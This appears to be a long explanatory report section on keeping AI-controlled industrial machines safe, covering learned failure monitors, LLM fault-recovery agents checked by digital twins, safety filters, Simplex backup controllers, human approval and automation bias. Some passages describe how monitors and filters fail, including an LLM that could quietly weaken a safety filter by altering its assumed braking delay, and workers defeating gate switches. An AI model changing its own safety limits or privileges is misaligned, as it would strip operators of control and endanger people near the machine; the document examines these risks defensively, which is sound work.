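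Learned monitors can catch problems that the written rules don't cover. A failure monitor can detect a torn carton, a slippery label and a bent gripper finger without a separate rule for each, if all three produce a similar pattern in the policy. The CAPSafe results also show that good models can recognise most unsafe actions from an accurate description. A model that found one leaning stack of boxes a month that the sensors and staff had missed could prevent an injury.

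SafeMind is the main evidence against expecting too much of this ability, since its models rarely noticed dangers that the instruction didn't mention. Late warnings and short memory are separate weaknesses. The larger model in Pu and colleagues' system receives only the last two images, and in one test it missed a hazard because the important clue was visible only in earlier ones. If a worker walked behind a pallet, such a monitor could have no images of the worker a few seconds later.

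A monitor that reads the policy's internal features is also limited by the policy's inputs. If the camera doesn't show a kneeling person, the features contain no trace of that person for the monitor to detect. The image-scoring part of Liu and colleagues' monitor partly avoids this problem by using its own image model, but if its images come from the robot's cameras, a dirty lens can still hide the person from both the policy and the image model.

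The most serious problem with using these monitors to protect people is how their training labels define failure. Researchers label an attempt a success if the robot completes its task. An attempt would therefore count as a success even if the palletiser hit a worker's shoulder on the way to placing a box correctly. A monitor trained on such labels may be good at predicting dropped boxes without learning to raise an alarm about the worker.

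### Adding a reason to stop, or giving permission to start

As with cameras that detect people, these weaknesses matter most when the monitor's output permits movement. Let C mean that all the required checks have passed, and let A mean that the monitor has raised an alarm. A monitor that can only stop the machine follows this rule:

may move = C and not A

Under this rule, the monitor can block the arm's movement but can never permit movement that would otherwise be blocked. If it misses the ladder, the arm behaves as it would have without a monitor. For a reactor or a standing legged robot, the alarm should request the safe state that the designers chose, or alert an operator.

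A monitor gives permission when its silence replaces one of the checks. If C′ is the list of checks without the person who looks behind the pallet, the rule becomes:

may move = C′ and not A

The formula is almost the same, but a miss can now kill someone. Suppose the full set of checks misses a person in the cell 1 time in 1,000, and the monitor misses them 1 time in 5. Adding the monitor as another reason to stop reduces the combined miss rate to 1 in 5,000 if its misses are independent of the checks' misses, but leaves it at 1 in 1,000 if the monitor misses everyone the checks miss. If the monitor instead replaces the look behind the pallet, the arm will start in 1 out of 5 cases where a person is hidden there and the remaining checks don't detect them.

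A monitor meant only to stop the arm can end up permitting motion without anyone deciding that it should. This happens if the arm resumes automatically when an alarm clears, or if an engineer shortens the scanner's protective field because the monitor has worked well for a year. After an alarm that might involve a person, the arm should therefore wait for the same deliberate reset that it needs after a gate has been opened.

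A learned monitor can safely change an entry in the checker's list of preconditions from true to unknown, but it should never change one from unknown to true. If the monitor reports that the stack on the pallet is leaning, the checker marks "the load is secure" as unknown and a worker inspects the stack. If the monitor reports that the stack looks fine, the entry stays as it was.

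## Testing commands against a model of the machine

A command can meet every written precondition and raise no alarm but fail because of how the machine responds to it. Suppose an agent lowers a reactor's temperature setpoint when the cooling valve is already fully open. The new value is within the permitted range, but the reactor can't reach it and keeps getting hotter. Catching such a command in advance requires predicting what the machine will do. In a process plant there is often time to simulate the outcome first. The controls of a moving arm or vehicle have only a fraction of a second, so they need a much simpler calculation.

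### From a fault to a tested command

The fault-recovery system that Vyas and colleagues propose makes slow, supervisory decisions, such as switching to a spare pump or cutting the feed to a reactor. Conventional controllers keep running the valves and motors throughout. When something breaks, the system goes through these steps:

1. **Monitor.** A conventional program compares the readings with normal operation and reports the type of fault. No language model takes part.
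2. **Plan.** A language model receives a map of the plant's operating states and the permitted transitions between them. It picks a low-risk route from the faulty state to a working one.
3. **Propose an action.** A second call to the model turns the route into commands, such as which pumps and valves to switch on, or into new setpoints.
4. **Simulate.** A digital twin starts from the plant's current state, with the fault included, and runs the commands forward.
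5. **Check.** A fixed program examines the simulated result. It looks at interlocks, operating limits, recovery time and overshoot, and at whether any valve would have to move faster than it can.
6. **Retry.** If a check fails, the model receives a message that names the problem, and tries again.
7. **Hand over.** If no proposal passes within the time allowed, a separate safety system takes control.

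Step 5 is an ordinary program, so a persuasive explanation from the language model can't change its result. The handover in step 7 works only if the time limit leaves the safety system enough time to act. If a reactor will run away in five minutes and full cooling needs two minutes to take effect, the language model has at most three minutes.

### Results on two simulated plants

The first test plant was a simulation of a laboratory mixing rig in Hamburg, in which three tanks fill in turn and then empty into a fourth through either a main pump or a bypass pump. The second was a simulated reactor with a cooling jacket, where the language model could change the setpoints for temperature, level and feed. The table shows how many runs ended in recovery.

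| Plant | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Main pump fails | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing | Main pump weakens | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing | Main line clogs | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing | Sensor fails | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing | Leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor | Deposits reduce cooling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor | Outlet pump weakens | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
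| Reactor | Cooling valve sticks nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

For the mixing plant, the paper reports success in 51 of 60 runs for GPT-4o-mini and 60 of 60 for the other model, but five faults with ten runs each make only 50. The extra ten are probably the fault-free trials that the researchers ran with each model beforehand. The published overall average running times support this, because they come out right only if they include a sixth set of somewhat shorter runs. On the faults alone, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41 of 50 runs (82%), compared with the published 85%.

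Planning took 2.4 seconds with both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. Choosing the action took 2.2 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and 3.0 with GPT-4o-mini. A complete run on the mixing plant averaged 33 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and 41 with GPT-4o-mini, because it included several decisions as well as database searches and simulations.

GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that the recovery needed. In the weakened-pump scenario, the planning step chose the right route, but the action step often started the weak main pump as well, and 71 of the 184 items it switched on should have stayed off. In the failed-sensor scenario, the planning step chose the bypass even though the normal route still worked. Error messages led to successful corrections in only 44% and 33% of the runs that needed them, respectively. Vyas and colleagues suggest restricting the action step to equipment on the chosen route,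 which would rule out the mistake in the weakened-pump scenario.

On the reactor, the two models differed most when the cooling valve stuck. GPT-4.1-mini needed about two retries on average and always found workable setpoints, while GPT-4o-mini usually ran out of attempts. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 23 of 30 runs, but the other seven weren't necessarily accidents, because the study counts a run as a failure whenever the fallback takes over, even if the plant keeps operating. When deposits reduced the cooling, the successful response was to cut the feed, which reduced both the heat and the amount of product.

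These results are encouraging for a prototype but are weak evidence about a real plant. The monitoring step identified the fault for the models, although diagnosis is often the hard part. Fifty successes in a row are also compatible with a substantial failure rate, since a system that failed 6% of the time would still have such a run nearly one time in 20. Both models were small and are now old, so newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but using them would not show whether the simulation matches the plant.

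### Fixed rules, simulation or a second language model

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), a companion guide by the same group, compares two ways to check a proposal. A rule-based check tests whether the next state is reachable and whether the named equipment exists and suits that state, much like the precondition checkers described earlier. It takes almost no time, so the system can retry often, but it can't detect when the machine is unable to reach a permitted temperature. A simulation can, but it takes longer and allows fewer retries. When few attempts are available, the rejection message should specify which limit the proposal broke and by how much.

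The tutorial gives no performance figures, but it advises against using a language model when existing rules already cover the problem, the possible faults are few, or the plant needs a response within milliseconds. By that standard, the mixing plant hardly needs one. A failed or weakened pump, a clogged line and a leak all call for the bypass, and a failed sensor calls for the normal route. Once the monitoring step has identified the fault, a five-row table would give the correct route every time. The mixing results show that a language model can use plant knowledge, but not that it does better than a simple program.

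Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) later ran a harder test in *OperAItor*, using a simulated reactor and distillation column with 11 interlocks and 22 alarms. They tried 20 scenarios, each with one to three simultaneous faults. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 ended with the plant stopped, at an assumed cost of $399,000 compared with fault-free operation. They then ran four small language models with five arrangements for checking the models' proposals: no check beyond whether a command could run, a language model as judge, a digital twin, fixed rules alone, and fixed rules with a prediction of the consequences.

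With three of the models, checking proposals reduced stops to between five and eight and recovered $209,000 to $265,000. The effect of the choice of check was clearest with the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. Its runs ended in 13 stops without a check, 15 with the language-model judge and seven with fixed rules. The difference between 13 and 15 could be chance in a set of 20, but the judge clearly did not provide the protection that the rules did. A language-model judge also did badly in the SENTINEL tests of household plans.

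An agent could not override the interlocks in these tests, so a wrong decision usually led to lost production. In four scenarios where the condenser had lost its cooling, the researchers found no single permitted action that would prevent a shutdown. An agent that keeps trying to recover in such a case only delays the shutdown, and the interlock still needs to act.

### What changes on real equipment

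An earlier version of the framework ran on physical hardware as well as in simulation. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) first asked language models to find routes through abstract maps of 4 to 25 operating states. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five retries, while a small Llama model found one on only 30% of the largest maps. A standard search program solves such problems almost instantly and without error.

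The second task was to hold two small laboratory heaters at a target average temperature while a fan blew on one of them. Decisions took 34 seconds on average, and up to 73, on the real heaters, compared with an average of 12 seconds on a digital twin. The researchers attribute the difference to the real heaters continuing to run while the model retried. Each new reading conflicted with the state on which the model had based its previous answer, which led to more retries. The twin paused during each decision. The simulated plant in *OperAItor* also paused, so that paper's results do not include the effect of slow answers.

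A conventional controller did better than the language model, GPT-3.5, on both the real heaters and the twin. Its average temperature error was 0.76 degrees on the heaters, compared with 1.03 for GPT-3.5, and 0.21 on the twin, compared with 0.62. The conventional controller's error was more than three times as large on the heaters as on the twin. Starting temperatures and room conditions varied on the hardware, which may account for some of this difference, but a test on the twin alone would have understated both controllers' errors on the hardware.

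The language model was also a poor substitute for a simulator. In one example, its prediction of a heater's temperature 30 seconds ahead was 3.3 degrees too high. It sometimes left out heat losses or calculated the whole 30 seconds in one step. Such predictions should come from a physical model that engineers have tested.

### How a digital twin misleads

Even a mathematically correct simulation can lead to approval of a harmful command if it starts from the wrong state. For example, if the plant database records a drain valve's commanded state as its measured state, the simulation may predict that a tank will fill normally when liquid is actually running out through the valve.

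Another limitation, which Vyas and colleagues acknowledge, is that their twin can test a command only against faults that somebody has already modelled. If a real pipe has an unknown blockage, liquid still flows freely through the simulated pipe. This limitation is serious because the system's main attraction is that it might deal with unexpected faults.

Drift is harder to notice because the twin was once accurate. Pumps wear, deposits build up and sensors lose their calibration, while the twin keeps its old values. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) measured how often a building's controller made a different decision from the one it would have made with true readings. The rate rose from 1.2% without sensor drift to 7.0% at eight times the normal drift. Versions designed to filter out sensor faults did slightly worse,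 at 8.6%. Energy use and comfort barely changed, but a building tolerates small, reversible errors that a reactor may not.

A faulty sensor can give the controller and the twin the same wrong reading. One of the faults in *OperAItor* makes a pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. The reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar, and as the controller tries to hold the reading there, the true pressure rises toward 4.2 bar. A twin that starts from the same reading would begin at 3.0 bar and predict a comfortable safety margin. An interlock that measures the true pressure would stop the heating and open the vents at 4.0 bar. Vyas and Mercangöz gave their interlocks the true values from the simulation. A real plant would need a separate pressure sensor for the interlock, and that sensor could also fail.

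The digital twin was also an exact copy of the simulated plant, and the tests did not cover errors in the twin's starting state. The results are therefore a best case for this type of check.

More checks don't help if they all use the same simulation. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) reports that an average of 97.5% of a robot's instrument placements passed their checks, but both the placements and the checks were done in simulation. The paper warns that several checks can accept the same wrong evidence and calls for independent physical measurements.

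For slow changes, the tutorial recommends continuing to compare the prediction with the plant after the command goes out. If the twin predicted a fall of two degrees in the first minute and the temperature has risen by one, the system should abandon the plan and hand over control. Engineers can also run each simulation several times with different starting values. In the pressure example, a run that started 1.2 bar higher would have revealed the danger. Neither method protects a person if the command's first movement is harmful.

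### The braking-distance condition

A *safety filter* sits between a fast controller and the motors. It changes or blocks any command that would take the machine out of its safe region. For a vehicle that drives straight towards a stationary obstacle, the distance to the obstacle must exceed the stopping distance, calculated as for the driverless trucks earlier:

d > v²/(2a) + vτ

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed, a is the deceleration that the brakes can guarantee, and τ is the delay before they take effect. At 2 m/s, with braking at 1 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the vehicle needs:

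2²/(2 × 1) + 2 × 0.5 = 2 + 1 = 3 metres

As with a robot arm, this distance is too short if a learned policy is still accelerating the vehicle during the delay. With an acceleration of 1 m/s², the vehicle would need 4.25 metres to stop. A person walking towards it increases the distance needed, as in the earlier separation formulas.

A filter could do nothing until the distance reached 3 metres and then brake as hard as possible. This would be safe under the stated assumptions, but the vehicle would lurch and might throw its load.

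### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* lets the filter intervene gradually. It measures how far the machine is from the edge of its safe region. For the vehicle, it can be the spare distance:

h = d − v²/(2a) − vτ

The machine is in its safe region as long as h is zero or more. The filter allows only commands that satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which the spare distance h changes, and α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The spare distance may shrink quickly when it is large, but only slowly as it approaches zero, and it must not shrink at all at zero. So h at time t is never less than h(0)·e^(−αt), which shrinks toward zero but never becomes negative. A function is a control barrier function only if the machine always has a command available that meets the condition.

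Let u be the commanded acceleration, with negative values for braking. The spare distance changes at the rate −v − (v/a + τ)u, so the condition becomes:

u ≤ (αh − v)/(v/a + τ)

With α set to 0.5 per second, the filter imposes these limits at 2 m/s:

| Distance to the obstacle | Spare distance h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 m | 6.5 m | +0.5 m/s² |
| 7 m | 4 m | 0 |
| 5 m | 2 m | −0.4 m/s² |
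| 3 m | 0 | −0.8 m/s² |

If the policy commands an acceleration of 0.3 m/s² at a distance of 5 metres, the filter brakes at 0.4 m/s² instead. If the policy is already braking at 0.6 m/s², the filter does not change the command. Even at the edge of the safe region, the required braking is within the 1 m/s² the brakes can provide.

An arm has several joints and many possible points of contact, so each point gets its own condition. A small optimisation program finds the joint speeds that meet every condition and stay as close as possible to the policy's command. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes control barrier functions as fast and minimally invasive for this reason. The filter doesn't have to predict why the policy produced a movement, and engineers can retrain the policy without redesigning the filter.

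### Simplex: switching to a simpler controller

The *Simplex* arrangement switches from a complex controller to a simple one when the machine gets close to danger. Engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on critical systems and updating control software while it was running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple controller designed for dangerous situations, and a monitor that decides which controller runs the machine.

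The vehicle's simple controller could brake in a straight line at a fixed rate. It is much easier to verify because it doesn't have to deliver anything or find a way around the obstacle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this design as separating capability from authority. The learned controller may be far more capable, but it moves the machine only while the monitor permits it.

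A second copy of the learned controller would be a poor backup for the same reason a second copy of a person detector would be. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours a backup that uses a different algorithm or a different kind of sensor.

The monitor must switch to the simple controller early enough for it to prevent harm. At 2 m/s, the vehicle moves 0.2 metres between checks if the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds. The monitor must therefore switch at 3.2 metres, because the vehicle could be too close by the next check. For the reactor, the simple controller must take over before a runaway starts and bring the reactor to the safe state the engineers have chosen.

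The simple controller's *region of attraction* is the set of states from which it can bring the machine back to safety. Engineers often have to calculate this region for the worst conditions, such as a full load on a wet floor, so the monitor takes control more often than necessary on a dry floor. A safety filter usually interferes less, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step and can *chatter*, meaning its output switches rapidly back and forth.

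Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce unnecessary takeovers by calculating the safe region for the current conditions and choosing among several simple controllers. They report that this method kept a mobile robot safe when they introduced faults and protected it from the mistakes of a controller trained by imitation.

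### What the guarantees assume

Both methods have mathematical guarantees that hold only if their assumptions are true. The table shows what can happen to the vehicle in the example when one assumption is wrong. In each case, the vehicle is travelling at 2 m/s and begins an emergency stop when the measured distance reaches 3 metres.

| Assumption | What is actually true | Speed on impact |
|---|---|---|
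| The sensor never overestimates the distance | The obstacle is 0.5 m closer than the reading | 1.0 m/s |
| The brakes achieve 1 m/s² | A heavier load reduces this to 0.7 m/s² | 1.1 m/s |
| The delay is at most 0.5 seconds | An overloaded computer takes 1 second | 1.4 m/s |
| The motors and brakes obey the command | The motor drive ignores it | 2.0 m/s |

Engineers can allow for the first three errors by adding distance if they know how large the errors can get. No amount of extra distance helps when the sensors miss an obstacle entirely, because the filter then calculates the spare distance to something further away. The problem in the last row requires a separate way to cut the power or apply the brakes.

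Adding a language model as a slow supervisor makes formal proofs harder. Du and Chan found that more capable systems often came with weaker formal assurances, and they consider the widespread lack of stability proofs the field's central open problem. In their framework, the language model's output passes through a safety filter, so the model must not be able to change the filter's values for braking, delay and minimum distance. If it could shorten the assumed delay to complete a delivery, it would remove the filter's protection without breaking any rule.

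### A filter around a learned policy on a real arm

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) puts a barrier-function filter around π₀.₅, a vision-language-action model. The system builds a three-dimensional map of the occupied space from depth sensors, then solves Poisson's equation in the empty space. The solution is a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in the empty space, so it can serve as h without a separate formula for each object. The filter applies the barrier condition at points all over the arm and on whatever the gripper is holding.

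Calculating the function at a resolution of 1 cm throughout the workspace took 262 milliseconds, which is too slow when people are moving nearby. Using a resolution of 3 cm overall and 1 cm only around the task reduced this to 8.5 milliseconds.

The researchers first ran 1,600 simulated attempts with each method in cluttered scenes:

| Method | No collision | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
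| Policy without a filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| Earlier filter that protects only the gripper | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| New filter, ignoring the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| New filter | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

The new filter prevented far more collisions than the earlier one, but the arm completed fewer tasks. In some attempts, the policy repeatedly commanded a movement that the filter blocked. Collisions still occurred in nearly 9% of attempts, which shows that the assumptions can fail even in simulation. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles that the sensors did not detect, objects that slipped in the gripper, and errors in how the simulator models contact.

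The policy in the hardware test learned from 430 demonstrations of putting a banana into a bowl on an otherwise clear table. Two laser scanners and two stereo cameras supplied the map. The policy issued a new plan ten times a second, the barrier function updated 40 times a second, and the filter corrected the joint speeds 150 times a second. On a cluttered table, the unfiltered arm completed the task but hit several objects. With the filter, it completed the task without touching any. In a longer run, the arm placed the banana twice while avoiding a person and a ball that repeatedly got in its way.

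This shows that the calculation is fast enough to work on a real arm with a learned policy. The paper describes demonstrations without reporting a number of trials, so it gives no collision rate. The filter's value for h stayed positive throughout, but the filter calculated h from its own map, so h would also have stayed positive near an object missing from the map.

The guarantee also depends on how fast the person moves. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 50 mm between updates of the barrier function. If the hand approaches faster than the arm can move away, no permitted command will satisfy the condition, so the person still needs the separation distance or a limit on contact force.

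The arm has to touch the banana and the bowl, so the system deletes both from the map. It finds them with a learned object detector, which draws a box around each one. If somebody reaches into the bowl, their hand may be inside the bowl's box. The system could then delete the hand along with the bowl, and the filter would let the gripper close on the hand.

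## Human approval, false alarms and bypassed safeguards

Requiring a person to approve a dangerous step before the machine takes it adds protection only if that person uses evidence the AI system doesn't have. A person standing beside that arm would see the hand in the bowl. People on site can also look behind a pallet, call out a name or smell a leak, and they may know that a contractor went into the cell ten minutes ago.

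### What an approval needs

If the palletising assistant sends the supervisor the message "Fault cleared. Restart cell 4?", the supervisor can answer in a second, but only by trusting the assistant. A more useful request would be: "The arm will swing from the conveyor to the pallet at full speed, holding a 12-kilogram box. The scanner does not cover the floor behind the pallet. Who has looked there since the gate last opened?" The supervisor now knows what will move and that the software can't detect whether anyone is behind the pallet.

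Before answering an approval request, the supervisor needs time to walk to the cell or call somebody who is there, and the authority to refuse. If supervisors have to explain lost output to a manager only when they refuse, they will approve most requests. Refusing should not take more clicks than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people doing an AI-assisted annotation task were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

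*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) points out that a record of someone accepting work doesn't establish that the work is correct. A log entry such as "looked behind the pallet at 14:05, nobody there" is more useful than one that records only who pressed the approval button, because it records what the person checked.

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations from the AI help. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. But *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* found that explanations helped factory workers identify defective electronic products from images, in a task designed with Siemens. One possible reason for the difference is that those workers could compare the explanation with the image. A supervisor who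 can't see the cell has nothing to compare an explanation with.

### The agencies' guidance on AI in operational technology

On 3 December 2025, the NSA announced joint guidance on AI in operational technology (NSA, 2025). CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote it with seven partner agencies, and the nine agencies come from seven countries. Under the guidance, people are ultimately responsible for functional safety. It also recommends limiting how far AI can actively control equipment without a human in the loop.

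The guidance suggests using the plant's existing change-approval procedure for AI systems that only make recommendations. It urges more caution with systems that control equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The table applies four of the guidance's recommendations to the cooled reactor described earlier. The examples and numbers are illustrative, since the guidance leaves each plant to set its own limits.

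| Recommendation | Example on the reactor |
|---|---|
| Human decision points | The AI may adjust the coolant flow, but an operator must approve any increase in the feed |
| Known safe bounds | The control system rejects every temperature setpoint above 80°C |
| Thresholds for returning to non-AI control | A conventional controller takes over if the AI's temperature predictions are more than 2 degrees out for five minutes |
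| Alternative sensors for checking AI output | A technician measures the coolant pipe with a separate thermometer |

The guidance warns against letting language models make safety decisions, as quoted earlier, because AI may be unreliable and may invent plausible but false data. Under that advice, a language model could summarise the palletiser's fault log but should not decide whether the cell is empty. The guidance is voluntary. According to its disclaimer, it imposes no requirements and does not override existing legal obligations.

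Organisations may not be able to sustain a return to manual control for long. The IT Nerd (2026), in an article on the security of operational technology, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. A plant that keeps its conventional controllers working can switch off the AI without resorting to fully manual operation.

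The guidance also claims that human oversight keeps people trained for emergencies, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automation erodes the skills oversight needs and leaves people least prepared for rare events. Both could be right about different jobs, since an operator gets practice from working out a setpoint before seeing the AI's answer but not from watching a screen for eight hours.

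The reactions in SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* were favourable. Marcus Fowler of the security company Darktrace supported the caution about using language models for safety decisions, but Darktrace had contributed to the guidance, so his praise is not independent. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that vendors may have to disclose more about their models and that regulators are increasing their scrutiny.

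Government bodies have since added to this advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from ASD's ACSC, covers AI agents in general and gives more detail on when they need approval. NIST, the American standards institute, is planning a guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The outline in Sheh and Stanley's *Concept Note* (2026) includes fail-safe operation and human oversight.

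### Why most alarms can be false

The joint guidance tells operators to compare a system's false alarms with the *base rate*, which is how often the danger is really present. This matters a great deal when the danger is rare. Suppose somebody is in danger in 1 of every 1,000 restarts. A monitor catches 95% of the dangerous cases and raises a false alarm in 2% of the safe ones. In 100,000 restarts, the results would be:

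| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger present | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No danger | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, or about 1 in 22. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

Here p is the share of restarts that are dangerous, d is the share of dangerous restarts the monitor catches, and f is the share of safe restarts that trigger a false alarm. Raising d to 99% barely helps, because only about 1 alarm in 21 is then real. Cutting f to 0.2% makes about 1 in 3 real.

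At a site with 50 cells that each restart 20 times a day, this monitor would raise about 21 alarms a day, about 20 of them false. If each alarm stops a cell for ten minutes while somebody investigates, the site loses three and a half hours of cell time a day. If the alarm shows where the suspicious object is, and a nearby worker can check it in one minute, the loss falls to 21 minutes.

The effect on workers' attention is harder to calculate but potentially more serious. A worker who has walked to the cell for 20 false alarms in a row has good reason to expect another. If workers properly investigate only half the alarms, the monitor and the workers together catch 47.5% of the dangers instead of 95%. A less sensitive monitor that catches 80% could protect people better if it raises few enough false alarms that workers properly investigate every alarm.

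A restart can also be dangerous when the check raises no alarm. The probability of danger in that case is only about 1 in 20,000, but the same site makes 1,000 restarts a day, so it would have a dangerous restart without an alarm about every 20 days. Somebody therefore still has to look behind the pallet even when there is no alarm.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. A person with this bias may follow a system's wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system didn't report it.

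*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly fell sharply:

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
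|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the evidence themselves but still often followed wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't show how often people would make such errors with a real product.

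*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the studies that found bias used online workers who had no knowledge of the task or stake in it. Studies that gave experts tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence or none. Factory technicians may therefore be less prone to the bias, since they know the machine and may be the ones who get hurt. But the Dratsch experiment suggests that expertise alone is not enough to prevent it, and none of these studies measured how people approve machine movements.

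A review cited by *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent it. Requiring people to make a decision before they see the AI's recommendation may help more. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), people then rely less on the recommendation, although they prefer designs that don't require this. At the palletiser, the worker could enter "clear" or "not clear" for the area behind the pallet before the assistant shows its own assessment.

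Giving an assistant a narrow task can make the problem worse. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a model given a specific task may omit an unexpected hazard it would otherwise report, and that a person who trusts the model will then have trouble noticing it. If the supervisor asks only whether the jam is gone, the assistant may answer correctly without mentioning the ladder against the arm.

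### How often people defeat safeguards

Defeating a safeguard means making it ineffective, for instance by taping a spare actuator to a gate switch. The lawsuit over the death at Dundee alleges something similar. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a survey of 839 people, most of them workplace safety professionals. They estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines in the companies they supervised, temporarily for a particular job on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. Permanent defeat is especially dangerous because it also puts people who don't know about it at risk.

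The respondents saw movable guards, such as interlocked gates, as the main target. About 45% said people defeated these frequently or permanently, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. The jobs they named most often were:

| Job | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Troubleshooting and clearing faults | 63.3% |
| Setting up and adjusting | 52.1% |
| Repair | 51.1% |

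These jobs often require someone to watch the machine move. If the manufacturer provides no safe way to do that, defeating the gate switch may be the quickest way to find the fault. Half of the respondents said a superior had known about a defeated safeguard, and 21% had seen the manufacturer's employees defeat one.

Where managers tolerated defeating safeguards, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. They were also about twice as likely to report that a defeated safeguard had caused an accident (36.8% compared with 17.9%). This does not prove that tolerance caused the accidents, since tolerance and defeated safeguards were both more common in small companies, whose machines may differ in other ways.

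All these figures are estimates from people who chose to answer, not results from inspecting a random sample of machines. DGUV reached many of the respondents through safety events and social media. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item about the same survey, gives an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from manipulated safeguards. Even if the true numbers are much lower, an AI system can't safely treat a gate as shut just because its switch signals that it is.

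Approval screens, like awkward safety gates, can give workers a reason to bypass them. If an assistant requires approval every few minutes, workers may share a password, leave the supervisor's account open or ask for an "approve all" button. The log would then show a named person's approval for restarts that nobody checked.

### Reducing the reason to bypass

Punishing people who bypass safeguards does not remove their reason for doing so. KAN (2012), a German commission on workplace safety standards, calls the design of the machine the most important means of prevention and says that later measures can only be corrective.

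Suppose the palletiser jams ten times a day and each jam takes 30 seconds to clear. If the arm then needs six minutes to return to its starting position and begin again, workers can save an hour a day by defeating the gate switch. If it can resume where it stopped within 30 seconds, they save only five minutes. Repairing the worn conveyor guide that causes the jams would save even more time, without anyone entering the cell. Some respondents to the DGUV survey also called for processes with fewer faults.

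Needless stops also lead workers to bypass safeguards. Speed and separation monitoring can reduce these stops because the robot slows down first. In the survey, 72% of respondents favoured "intelligent safeguards", including cameras that can distinguish people from machinery. Such a camera would prevent many false stops, but it performs a safety function if its output can block a necessary stop.

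For troubleshooting, *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* recommends special control modes and devices that allow movement only while somebody operates them. The slow manual mode with an enabling device, described earlier, is one example. But if the fault appears only at full speed, the worker won't see it in a mode limited to 250 mm per second and has a reason to bypass the gate again. A window with a clear view, or a high-speed camera inside the cell, could let them watch the machine run at full speed from outside.

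A few jobs may still require an override. It should cover one named safeguard, with a stated reason and another form of protection in place, and it should end automatically no later than the end of the shift. When it expires, the machine should go to its safe state and stay there until somebody has restored and tested the safeguard. ASD's ACSC gives similar advice for software permissions, saying that agents should not change their own privileges, or delegate tasks without approval, unless there are expiry timers and a record of who granted what. The assistant should never be able to grant or extend a machine override.

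The log helps engineers find the cause. If workers override the same gate 30 times in a month, the cell probably needs a better way to clear jams. The PLC can also check for unrecorded bypasses with what KAN calls plausibility tests. For example, if workers report clearing three jams by hand but the gate switch registered no opening, somebody has probably defeated the switch.

### Approving each action, approving a task, or supervising

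*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest but slowest form of human control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. The site with 50 cells would produce a restart request every 86 seconds. One remote supervisor could approve requests that often but could not check whether anyone was behind each pallet. A worker at each cell would get about 20 requests a day and could make that check.

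A person can instead approve a whole task within limits. An operator might let an AI system vary a column's steam flow by up to 3% for one shift, with the feed unchanged. The operator then makes fewer decisions, but has to judge beforehand whether every action within those limits is acceptable, including several small changes in the same direction.

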